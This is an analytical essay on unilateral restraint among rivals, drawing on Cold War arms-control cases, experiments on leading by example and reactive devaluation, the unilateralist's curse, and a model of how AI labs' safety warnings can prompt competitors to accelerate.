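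There are two accounts of how Soviet leaders read the decision. In the first, they did not believe it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls distrust of Nixon's order an important factor in Soviet decision-making. He and Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the program, interviewed scientists who had worked in it. All had been required to attend briefings where the KGB told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. The usual story was that the Americans had closed their government laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies, which no tour of a closed laboratory could disprove. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

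The FBI and the U.S. Army were encouraging the same belief. They had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to send messages claiming that a secret offensive program continued. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so.

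In the second account, the expansion had mainly domestic causes, and Nixon's announcement made little difference. The Soviet program dated from 1928, long before the United States had one. By the late 1960s Soviet biology was far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering and apparently saw weapons as the way to get it. His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program. Military planners also thought the Soviet Union was behind the United States in overall power, and they worried about a war with China.

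Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known from raw reports that the American program was over, but may not have told the officials below them. If so, the claim that the Americans were lying was less a mistake than a useful argument for anyone seeking funds. Leitenberg adds that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American disinformation, and that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed secret program.

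The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since the same two historians supply much of the evidence for both. Neither can be confirmed, because the documents from the years of the decision remain secret. Some of the evidence for distrust is also weaker than it looks. The health minister's visit came after the decision to expand, and the briefings show what the KGB told scientists, which may not have been what the leadership believed. The false messages did arrive at the right time to influence the decision. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, cautiously reports that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. The deception probably helped Smirnov and Ovchinnikov win an argument they would have made anyway.

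Nixon's decision may have had some of its intended effect inside the Soviet Defense Ministry, where one group considered biological weapons ineffective and, given the growing nuclear arsenal, unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that the American withdrawal might have strengthened that group's position. But other American behavior had the opposite effect. American biologists were making rapid progress in genetics with public money, and in 1970 a US Army journal ran an article on weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same was true in America.

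Zilinskas argues that Soviet planners also valued biological weapons for their secrecy, since an adversary could not defend against weapons it did not know about. By that logic, an American withdrawal could have made a secret Soviet program more valuable, which would make the two sides' restraint strategic substitutes. No document shows that Soviet leaders reasoned this way, but they could have done so even if they trusted Nixon.

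### Gorbachev stops nuclear testing alone

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted his country's nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to extend the halt beyond December if the United States also stopped testing. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium anyway, including once shortly after the Chernobyl reactor accident. Soviet tests did not resume until February 26, 1987, more than 18 months after the halt began, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

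In December 1986, Soviet leaders warned the Central Committee that abstaining from nuclear tests any longer might harm Soviet security. Their secret memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), now in the Wilson Center's archive, counted 23 American tests during the moratorium. They also valued the goodwill the moratorium had earned. To preserve it, they proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987 before resuming, and keeping that year's testing at about its level before the moratorium. The moratorium was therefore a real sacrifice, though it also served as a publicity campaign.

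Time reported that President Ronald Reagan's administration had dismissed the proposal as a "mere propaganda ploy". Officials also claimed that the Soviets had hurried through a series of tests beforehand and could stop for a few months without losing anything. In a government analysis of August 1986, now in the Reagan Library (1986), analysts judged that Gorbachev's latest extension was aimed primarily at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. The December memorandum suggests that the analysts understood this part of the motive well, but they had less reason to think that the Soviets were still losing nothing by the halt.

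The White House gave fuller reasons in a statement of December 19, 1985 (Reagan Library 1985). The first was that an earlier testing moratorium had, in its view, proved that moratoria could not be trusted. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing in 1958. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume, although it did not do so, while the Soviet Union said it would hold back as long as the Western powers did. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, citing the French tests and rising tension, and set off some 40 explosions within weeks.

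The statement also said that the United States needed better ways to verify limits on testing. The Soviet Union changed its position on verification considerably. In October 1985 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told an American colleague that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site. Cochran, an American physicist who helped organize the monitoring project, remembered this as an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. In December Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the moratorium, and *Time* noted that the administration suddenly began to listen. *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes a May 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site.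 The council's scientists were taking measurements in the Soviet Union by the end of that summer.

Better verification did not bring the United States into the moratorium. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the testing negotiations of these years, argue that opponents of a test ban had exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring in order to keep testing. The White House had also said that the United States would have to test nuclear weapons as long as it relied on them to deter attack, and no inspection could remove that reason. Gorbachev's reassurances did not address this main objection, which the administration could have held even if it had been convinced of his sincerity.

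The two countries did start talking about testing. In March 1986 Reagan invited Soviet scientists to examine an American method of measuring explosions, and experts from both sides met in Geneva that July. In September 1987 the governments agreed to begin full negotiations, and in 1988 each let the other's specialists measure an explosion at its test site. The moratorium may have helped by pressuring the administration to offer something. But on July 29, 1985, at almost the same time as Gorbachev's announcement, Reagan had invited Soviet experts to measure an American test, and he had been seeking better verification since 1982. The most important steps also came after Soviet testing had resumed. The Soviet Union was about to conduct its sixteenth test since the moratorium when the two sides announced full negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear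 Test Since Moratorium*.

Gorbachev followed some of Osgood's rules. He announced the halt in advance, carried it out and extended it even without a response. But he asked for a specific response, an American halt, which was what the administration least wanted to give. He also began with one large step, so he could not increase his offer gradually as the other side responded.

### Two speeches in the autumn of 1991

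The clearest example of reciprocated restraint began with a television address by President George H. W. Bush on September 27, 1991. Bush said the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, bring home the short-range nuclear weapons on its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make the American ones depend on a Soviet promise.

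Gorbachev replied on October 5 that he too would eliminate nuclear artillery and warheads for short-range missiles, remove short-range weapons from ships and take bombers off alert. He added a one-year halt in nuclear testing. In January 1992 Bush announced further cuts, and Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia, answered within a day. Koch (2018) notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time, although the figure includes cuts the government had planned before Bush's speech.

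The case that the American reductions influenced the Soviet ones is unusually good. The Soviet list followed the American one category by category, and there is also a record of what the two leaders said to each other. Bush telephoned Gorbachev before announcing his reductions on television. Koch describes Gorbachev's first reaction as somewhat cautious but positive. Gorbachev also approved Bush's plan to tell the public that he was optimistic about the Soviet response, so Bush had a fair idea of that response before he spoke. *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (History News Network, 2016) reports that Gorbachev telephoned on October 5 to spell out his own reductions.

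Bush's speech mainly changed the timing. The National Security Archive, a research institute that published the documents, points out that his initiatives took up ideas Gorbachev had proposed years earlier. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Its short-range nuclear weapons were spread across several republics, and leaders in both capitals had reason to want them collected before someone else took control of them. The Americans also had less use for their own short-range weapons, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved and many of the shells would have landed on countries that were now friendly.

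Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges were politically but not legally binding, and that neither side had a way to verify them. American officials later said that Russia had not fulfilled all of its pledges, which Russia denied. Without inspections or agreed counts, outsiders could not settle the dispute. Forgoing verification had allowed the two leaders to act within days, where a treaty would have taken years, but it also left the later Russian cuts open to permanent doubt.

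### A pledge not to destroy satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members, had to take shelter. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and called on other countries to do the same.

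The United States gave up an option it was unlikely to use. It had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it could go on testing interceptors against targets that left no debris in orbit. It also had more satellites to protect than anyone else. The pledge did not stop it from possessing anti-satellite missiles or attacking satellites in other ways, such as with lasers or nearby spacecraft. But the pledge was easy to verify, because radars in several countries would detect the debris from a test that violated it.

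Canada joined within weeks. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and others followed in 2022, and by late 2023, 37 states, including the United States, had made the commitment. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to do the same. Russia and China voted against it and India abstained.

Those three countries are the only ones apart from the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and none of them joined. Most of the states that did join had no such weapon and no known plan to test one, so they gave up even less than the Americans did. Their pledges may help build a norm that makes a future test more embarrassing, but they are very weak evidence that American restraint changed anyone's weapons program.

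Russia and China objected that the pledge did not limit the weapons themselves and suited a country that had finished its own tests. They preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space, which they had proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. The United States had rejected that treaty, partly because it would not have banned ground-launched missiles like those of Russia and China. Each side was offering the restraint that was easiest for it to accept. No country is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the two years after Harris's announcement, but such tests had always been rare, so none would be expected in that time even without a pledge. In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing a different kind of anti-satellite weapon, which the pledge did not cover.

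### How observers judge an opponent's concession

American officials in 1985 and Russian officials in 2022 both dismissed a rival's concession as worthless. They had some good reasons, but psychologists have found that people tend to value an offer less simply because an opponent made it. Lee Ross and his colleagues at Stanford University named this tendency reactive devaluation.

In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Ross and two colleagues described the same plan for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals to passersby in the San Francisco area, but varied who had supposedly proposed it. When they attributed it to Reagan, 90 percent of respondents thought it favored the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent when they attributed it to Gorbachev, who had actually proposed it.

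Some of that drop is reasonable. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet weapons than pedestrians in California did, and he was unlikely to propose something that left his country worse off, so his authorship was evidence about the plan. Ross and his colleagues therefore also studied offers whose details respondents could judge for themselves. Stanford students were then campaigning for the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises to them. The university could sell some shares at once, or it could set a deadline after which it would sell them all if apartheid continued. Students seemed to value each option less once it was on offer. With no word on which the university preferred, 69 percent considered the immediate sale the bigger concession. The share was 85 percent when students were told that the university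 was about to choose the deadline, and 40 percent when they were told that it was about to choose the immediate sale.

Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross later tested the idea again in a more serious conflict. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Jewish Israelis rated a plan their own government had written less favorably when they believed it came from the Palestinians.

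These experiments concern proposals. People also disagree about what completed acts mean, although an act such as dismantling a warhead should be harder to dismiss, because the warhead is gone whoever owned it. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program. The experiments tested whether concessions that required sacrifice would change people's beliefs about Iran.

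Costly signals changed some participants' beliefs, mostly those of people already inclined to trust others. The most suspicious updated less. The signals therefore widened the gap between skeptics and optimists, although in the standard models the same evidence should narrow it. If officials react the same way, a state that holds back weapons will mainly impress the people in the rival government who already favored cooperation. That could still matter if those people are close to power, as they were in Moscow in 1991.

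Intelligence analysts have more information than members of the public answering a survey, and more to lose from a mistake. The Reagan administration's analysts read Gorbachev's political motives quite accurately. It is less clear whether they or their superiors undervalued what he had given up, because officials determined to continue testing had little reason to estimate it carefully.

### What went with reciprocation

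Put side by side, the four cases do not follow the pattern that the costly-signal models would lead one to expect.

| Case | Cost to the state that moved first | What the rival could check | Whether the rival already wanted the same step | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | That known sites had closed, but not that work had ended | Some Soviet officers did, but the program's backers had more influence | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded its program |
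| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987 | High by the end | Most tests, with improving access | No | Kept testing but discussed verification |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low to moderate | Very little | Yes | Matched most of the steps in eight days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Any destructive test, but not the weapons | US allies did, Russia and China did not | Allies joined, Russia and China refused |

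Gorbachev's moratorium was the greatest sacrifice, but it did not get the response he asked for. Verification does not predict the responses either, since the 1991 reductions had almost none and the satellite pledge had plenty. The last condition fits best, because rivals reciprocated when they had their own reasons to take the same step and the first mover gave them an occasion to do it. Knowing that he would not be disarming alone made it easier for Gorbachev to persuade his generals in 1991, but a similar assurance was of no use to Reagan in 1985.

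Costly signals and verification are still relevant. A costly signal is supposed to help when distrust is the obstacle, but in at least two of these cases the obstacle was something else. Verification matters most after the rival has responded. The Soviet Union's signature on the Biological Weapons Convention looked like reciprocation for years because outsiders couldn't inspect its laboratories.

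Four cases cannot prove much more than that. All four are well known, and people tend to remember gestures that either succeeded spectacularly or failed scandalously. Three involve the same two countries. The successful case also differed from the others in several ways, including a friendly relationship between leaders, advance telephone calls and a collapsing state full of loose weapons. We can't tell which of these was essential by comparing only four cases. States also choose when to make gestures, and Bush went first when he had good reason to expect a response, so his timing may explain part of the success. Knowing what a rival did can also bias judgments about whether it "already wanted" to do it. This is least of a problem in the 1991 case, because Gorbachev's earlier proposals were on record.

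For AI, the biological case is probably the closest comparison. Other states can detect a nuclear explosion from the shaking ground and a shattered satellite from its debris, and inspectors could in principle count warheads. But a developer can copy a model in minutes and store it anywhere, and can move a paused training run to another data center or rename it. A rival who suspects this is in the position of the Soviet officials who believed that American germ research had moved to the universities, and showing that rival an empty building would not help. Large AI data centers are easier to find than a biology laboratory because they need many specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, but a rival can't tell from outside what the chips are computing.

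Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought nearly useless, while an AI developer that holds back a strong model loses customers every week. The developer's restraint is therefore more informative, but also harder to sustain for 18 months without a response from rivals.

Finally, governments made the decisions in each of these cases, and in the three Cold War cases the response of a single rival government mattered most. In 1991 Bush could telephone the one person whose answer he needed. No AI executive can do the same, because an AI company has several competitors. It also answers to investors and to a state that may want it to go faster. A government might see a company's pause as a national weakness and fund its rivals.

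## What a safety warning or a silence reveals about danger and progress

A rival can learn about danger from a developer's restraint even if it thinks the developer is ruthless, because a ruthless company may also stop when it finds something alarming. How much the rival should infer depends on what the developer knew that the rival did not, and on whether the developer would gain by seeming alarmed. The restraint can also show how far the developer has got, which may matter more to the rival than the danger.

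### Leading by example

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked why people follow a leader who cannot compel them and has reason to mislead them. In his model, team members share the value of what they produce, but only the leader knows how much their effort will yield. She gains from her colleagues' hard work whatever the yield, so they have no reason to believe her when she says the project is promising. But they can watch her work. Hard work is less worthwhile to her when the yield is low, so if she works hard enough, they can conclude that it is high. Her effort is a costly signal about the state of the world rather than about her character.

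A pause could work the same way if the hidden fact is how dangerous a technology is. The greater the danger, the more everyone gains each time a developer holds back, and the more willing an informed developer should be to go first.

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested the idea on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each round, a leader and a follower could each keep 40 pence or give it up. Each time a player gave it up, both players received 0, 30 or 60 pence. The three amounts were equally likely, and the leader always knew which applied. If the payment was 60, each player did better by giving up the 40 pence, whatever the other did. If it was 30, each did better by keeping the money, but they would get 60 pence each if both gave it up and only 40 if both kept it. If giving up the money stands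 for restraint, a payment of 60 represents a hazard so serious that any developer would stop on its own, and 30 represents one that justifies stopping together but not alone.

A follower who knows nothing about the payment expects 30 pence on average and should keep the 40. But if the follower sees the leader give up the money, the payment is probably 30 or 60, which averages 45, so the follower should give up the money too. A leader who foresees this should give up the money even when the payment is only 30.

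The researchers varied whether the follower could see the leader's choice, and whether the follower knew the payment too.

| | Only the leader knew, choice hidden | Only the leader knew, choice visible | Both knew, choice hidden | Both knew, choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gave when the payment was 30 | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
| Followers who gave when the payment was 30 | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
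| Average number of gifts per session, all payments | 76.75 | 117.25 | 86.5 | 80.75 |

When only the leader knew the payment, letting the follower see the leader's choice raised giving by about half. Followers copied 81 percent of the leaders' gifts and 92 percent of their refusals. With a payment of 30 pence, a leader who gave lost 10 pence but gained 30 if the follower gave too. Giving was therefore worthwhile if it made the follower at least 33 percentage points more likely to give, and the actual increase was 73 points.

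When both players knew the payment, followers matched only a third of the leaders' gifts at 30 pence, and total giving did not rise. Some followers evidently wanted to return a kindness, but too few to make leading by example profitable. Potters and colleagues therefore attribute the success of leading by example mainly to the information it conveyed, and they note that studies of reciprocity have had mixed results. In an experiment by Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003), people took less from a shared resource when they could see a leader's choice first. This experiment is closer to restraint because the players were deciding how much to take.

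If developers behave like these students, a pause will influence rivals most when they are unsure how serious a hazard is and believe the developer that paused knows. It will have less effect if every laboratory has already seen the hazard in its own models.

But the experiment made honesty easier than it would be in an AI race. A leader who knew the payment was zero had nothing to gain by luring the follower into giving, whereas a developer profits when a competitor stops, even if there is no danger. Suppose the follower's gift had also earned the leader 55 pence through reduced competition. With followers as trusting as the ones in Nottingham, she could have expected to recover the 40 pence she lost by giving, and followers would eventually have learned to ignore her. Hermalin's model also leaves out the possibility that one person's contribution makes another's less necessary. Potters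 and colleagues point out that in that case, letting a leader go first will often reduce the total. A rival might likewise do less if it thinks the leader's pause has already made the world safe enough.

### When others with the same option hold back

A developer can also learn from rivals who decline to do something it is considering. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who could each take the same step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The actors all want what is best for everyone, but each must estimate the step's value and may get it wrong. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic one decides for them all, a problem the philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

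If the step is in fact harmful and each of $N$ actors has a probability $p$ of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose that releasing a model has a true value of −1 and that developers' errors in estimating this value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would release it 16 percent of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one releases it is about half, and with ten it is 82 percent. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less.

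Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a rational actor deciding whether to release a model should estimate the value of releasing it on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. The actor can do this before it knows what the others have decided, because its own choice matters only if they all hold back. If someone else releases the model, the harm or benefit will come whatever the actor does.

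The adjustment can be large. Suppose a developer initially thinks a release is as likely to do good as harm, and represents its possible value with a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Its tests, which have errors of the same size, then suggest a value of +1. Half of that is probably error, so it should expect 0.5. If it learns that another developer with equally good but independent tests decided against the release, the figure falls to 0.06. If a second one also declined, it becomes negative. If they had all known about the unilateralist's curse, they would have been more cautious from the start. In the same setting, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

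This reasoning depends on why the others held back. If there was an even chance that the other developer lacked the computing capacity for a release, the expected value falls only from 0.5 to 0.39. If both developers relied on the same test, the other's decision adds little evidence, because any error in the test would have affected both. A company that declined a release to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit has revealed little about whether the release would benefit the public. A developer that counts only the laboratories with a finished model will also overlook those that chose never to build one. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some actors may be unable to take a step only because they long ago judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means.

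The same problem arises in reverse when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. If a joint pause fails as soon as one developer resumes, the developer that sees the least value in the pause decides whether it continues. Before resuming, that developer should consider that all the others, with their own evidence, thought the pause worth keeping.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is far from clear that history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to their peers in this way. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this admission as a reason to reject the advice. Bostrom and colleagues defend it on the grounds that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures,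 and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. A reader can reject their advice and still accept the narrower point that an informed peer's refusal is evidence.

One example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could make the same discovery. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he told his colleagues in Britain.

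### The missing fission papers

Other physicists were trying to organize a silence about nuclear fission. In February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that it might be necessary to stop publishing fission research because it could lead to extremely dangerous bombs. Joliot's group heard nothing more for weeks and published its finding that fission releases neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. Szilard's friends then telegraphed to ask whether the group would hold back its later results. Leading British physicists had agreed to help, and the group at Columbia University had delayed its own papers, but the French refused. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), they did not believe that everyone would comply, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who didn't. They also assumed the plan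 was the idea of two refugees with little standing.

Szilard thought that the Columbia group should keep silent anyway. Columbia could then read the French results while the French could not read Columbia's, and he expected this disadvantage to persuade them to stop publishing too. His colleague Enrico Fermi was not convinced, and unilateral silence was not properly tested. Physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later.

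Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing the articles on uranium that they regularly carried before the war. He concluded from this silence that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

Flyorov could infer a secret bomb project from the missing papers only because fission papers had been so common. Several laboratories had been competing to publish, so an abrupt halt needed an explanation. American physicists might instead have moved to other war work, as Soviet physicists had in 1941, when nuclear research there largely stopped. But the American papers had begun to disappear in 1940, well before the United States entered the war, which made that explanation less likely. The American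 censorship was also partly public. *Time* reported during the war that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of publications, and that *The Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice.

It is harder to tell whether Flyorov's inference changed Soviet policy. The biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* cites Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science at the State Defense Committee, as recalling that Flyorov's letters were one of the essential reasons for starting a Soviet program. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the letter addressed to him. A 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* also expresses doubt that the letter alone would have been enough.

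Spies had already given Moscow much better evidence. Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Soviet officials did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a project only in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also arrived, and he did not make it a crash program until after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. One attentive physicist had inferred from the silence that a bomb project existed, but the Soviet state was slow to act even on a detailed report.

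The silence may still have been worthwhile, because it hid technical results even though it revealed that they existed. In 1940, Fermi's group withheld, among other results, its finding that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists had wrongly concluded from their own measurements that graphite, a form of carbon, was unsuitable, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Publication would have corrected their mistake. A developer today that withholds a result likewise protects its details better than its existence, especially if the developer had been publishing similar results until then. Silence reveals much less when a developer has never published such results.

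### A warning that reaches a competitor

A safety warning can also reveal progress. A laboratory that warns the makers of widely used software about a flaw its model has found also shows competitors that its model can find such flaws. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* examines when such a warning will lead a competitor to speed up, and which laboratories will keep quiet because they fear that response.

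The laboratory in the model knows three things its rival does not: whether its tests have produced evidence of a hazard, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and how much it would cost to prepare a report (for example, to have the evidence checked and remove details that attackers could use). If it has found a hazard, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It cannot fake a warning, because others can verify the evidence, so a warning proves that the hazard is real. A warning also suggests, but does not prove, that the laboratory is advanced, because hazards turn up more often in advanced research but can also turn up earlier.

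The rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Suppose it would gain 10 by accelerating against an advanced laboratory, whose market is worth contesting early, and nothing against a less advanced one. Accelerating normally subtracts 2 from the rival's payoff, and a confirmed hazard subtracts another 2 in expected damage. After a warning, the rival will therefore accelerate only if it believes the laboratory is at least 40 percent likely to be advanced.

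The rest of the example uses these symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Share of laboratories that are advanced, among those that have found a hazard | 0.6 |
| $u$ | Belief that the laboratory is advanced at which the rival gains nothing and loses nothing by accelerating after a warning | 0.4 |
| $K_L$ | Loss to a less advanced laboratory if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| $K_H$ | Loss to an advanced laboratory if the rival accelerates | 2 |
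| $C$ | Highest possible cost of preparing a report (every cost from 0 to $C$ is equally likely) | 5 |
| $b$ | Laboratory's benefit from reporting, before subtracting any costs | 1.4, then 2.1 |
| $x$ | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | Found below |

A laboratory reports a hazard if the benefit $b$ exceeds the cost of preparing the report plus the expected loss from its rival accelerating. Since the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $C$, the share of advanced laboratories that report a hazard is $(b - K_H x)/C$, and the share of less advanced ones is $(b - K_L x)/C$. Advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they stay silent more often. If the benefit is 1.4 and the rival accelerates after half of all warnings, a less advanced laboratory reports whenever preparing the report costs less than 0.9, but an advanced one only if it costs less than 0.4. At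 a cost of 0.7, the less advanced laboratory would report and the advanced one would stay silent, even if both had the same evidence.

The rival knows this and takes it into account. If it never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, and 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced ones. Acceleration would then be worthwhile. But if it always accelerated, no advanced laboratory would report at a benefit of 1.4, because the loss of 2 would be greater than the benefit. Only less advanced laboratories would issue warnings, and accelerating would be pointless. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough to keep the share of warnings from advanced laboratories at 40 percent, where it is indifferent between its two options:

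$$\frac{q(b-K_Hx)}{(1-q)(b-K_Lx)}=\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The left side is the ratio of warnings from advanced laboratories to warnings from less advanced ones. The right side is the ratio at which the rival breaks even. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x=\frac{b}{b^\dagger}, \qquad b^\dagger=K_H+\frac{(1-q)\,u\,(K_H-K_L)}{q-u}$$

The benefit from reporting at which pursuit becomes certain is $b^\dagger$, which equals 2.8 in the example. The formula applies when $q > u$ and $b \le b^\dagger$. If $q \le u$, a warning never triggers pursuit, because even a randomly chosen hazard finding would not make acceleration worthwhile.

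| | $b = 1.4$ | $b = 2.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pursuit after a warning | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Share of advanced laboratories that report a hazard | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Share of less advanced laboratories that report a hazard | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Warnings per 1,000 hazard findings | 120 | 180 |
| Warnings followed by pursuit, per 1,000 hazard findings | 60 | 135 |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |

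In this model, a rival learns much less from silence than Flyorov did. Suppose a fifth of all laboratories have found a hazard, and only a tenth of the others are advanced. With a benefit of 1.4, silence lowers the probability the rival assigns to a hazard from 20 to 18 percent, and barely changes the probability it assigns to the laboratory being advanced. Laboratories are nearly always silent, so the rival learns little from one more silence and keeps to its schedule.

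A voluntary warning also suggests less progress than a compulsory one. If a law made every laboratory publish its hazard findings, the rival would know that 60 percent of the published findings came from advanced laboratories, and it would accelerate after each one. When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories withhold them more often than other laboratories do, so the rival has reason to doubt that the sender is advanced.

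### Subsidies, private reports and accidents

A government that wants more warnings might reward laboratories for publishing them. In the example, a reward of 0.7 would raise the benefit of warning from 1.4 to 2.1. If the rival still accelerated after only half of all warnings, the reward would draw in so many advanced laboratories that the rival's belief that a warning came from one would rise to 0.51. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which deters some advanced laboratories from warning, until its belief returns to 0.4. The number of warnings rises by half, but the number that lead the rival to accelerate more than doubles. An official who checked only that the warnings were accurate and that the mix of laboratories sending them had not changed would not notice that the race had sped up.

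Ding tests how much this result depends on the model's simplifications. With many possible rivals whose costs of acceleration differ, a reward does raise their belief that the sender is advanced, but by less than it would if the rivals did not respond. Warnings and pursuit still increase together.

A warning can lead to more pursuit without causing more accidents, because it also lets defenders fix the problem. Ding finds that warnings reduce the risk of an accident on average if a laboratory's only reason to report is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. Such a laboratory reports only when it values the protection more than everything it loses by reporting, including the extra accident risk from pursuit. Its decision to report therefore shows that the warning does more good than harm. An outside reward weakens this conclusion, since a laboratory may then publish for the money.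 The conclusion can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own users but sets off a race that endangers other people.

Suppose a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, acceleration raises it by 4, and the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident. Without a reward, the laboratory's benefit from reporting is 0.75, which is 3 percent of 25. Per 100,000 hazard findings, warnings prevent about 124 accidents without a reward and 135 with a reward of 0.3, which is the most any reward can achieve. With a reward of 0.65, which raises the benefit to 1.4, they prevent 120. With a reward of 1.35, which raises the benefit to 2.1, they prevent none on balance, because the rival accelerates after three quarters of the warnings and the added risk cancels out the protection.

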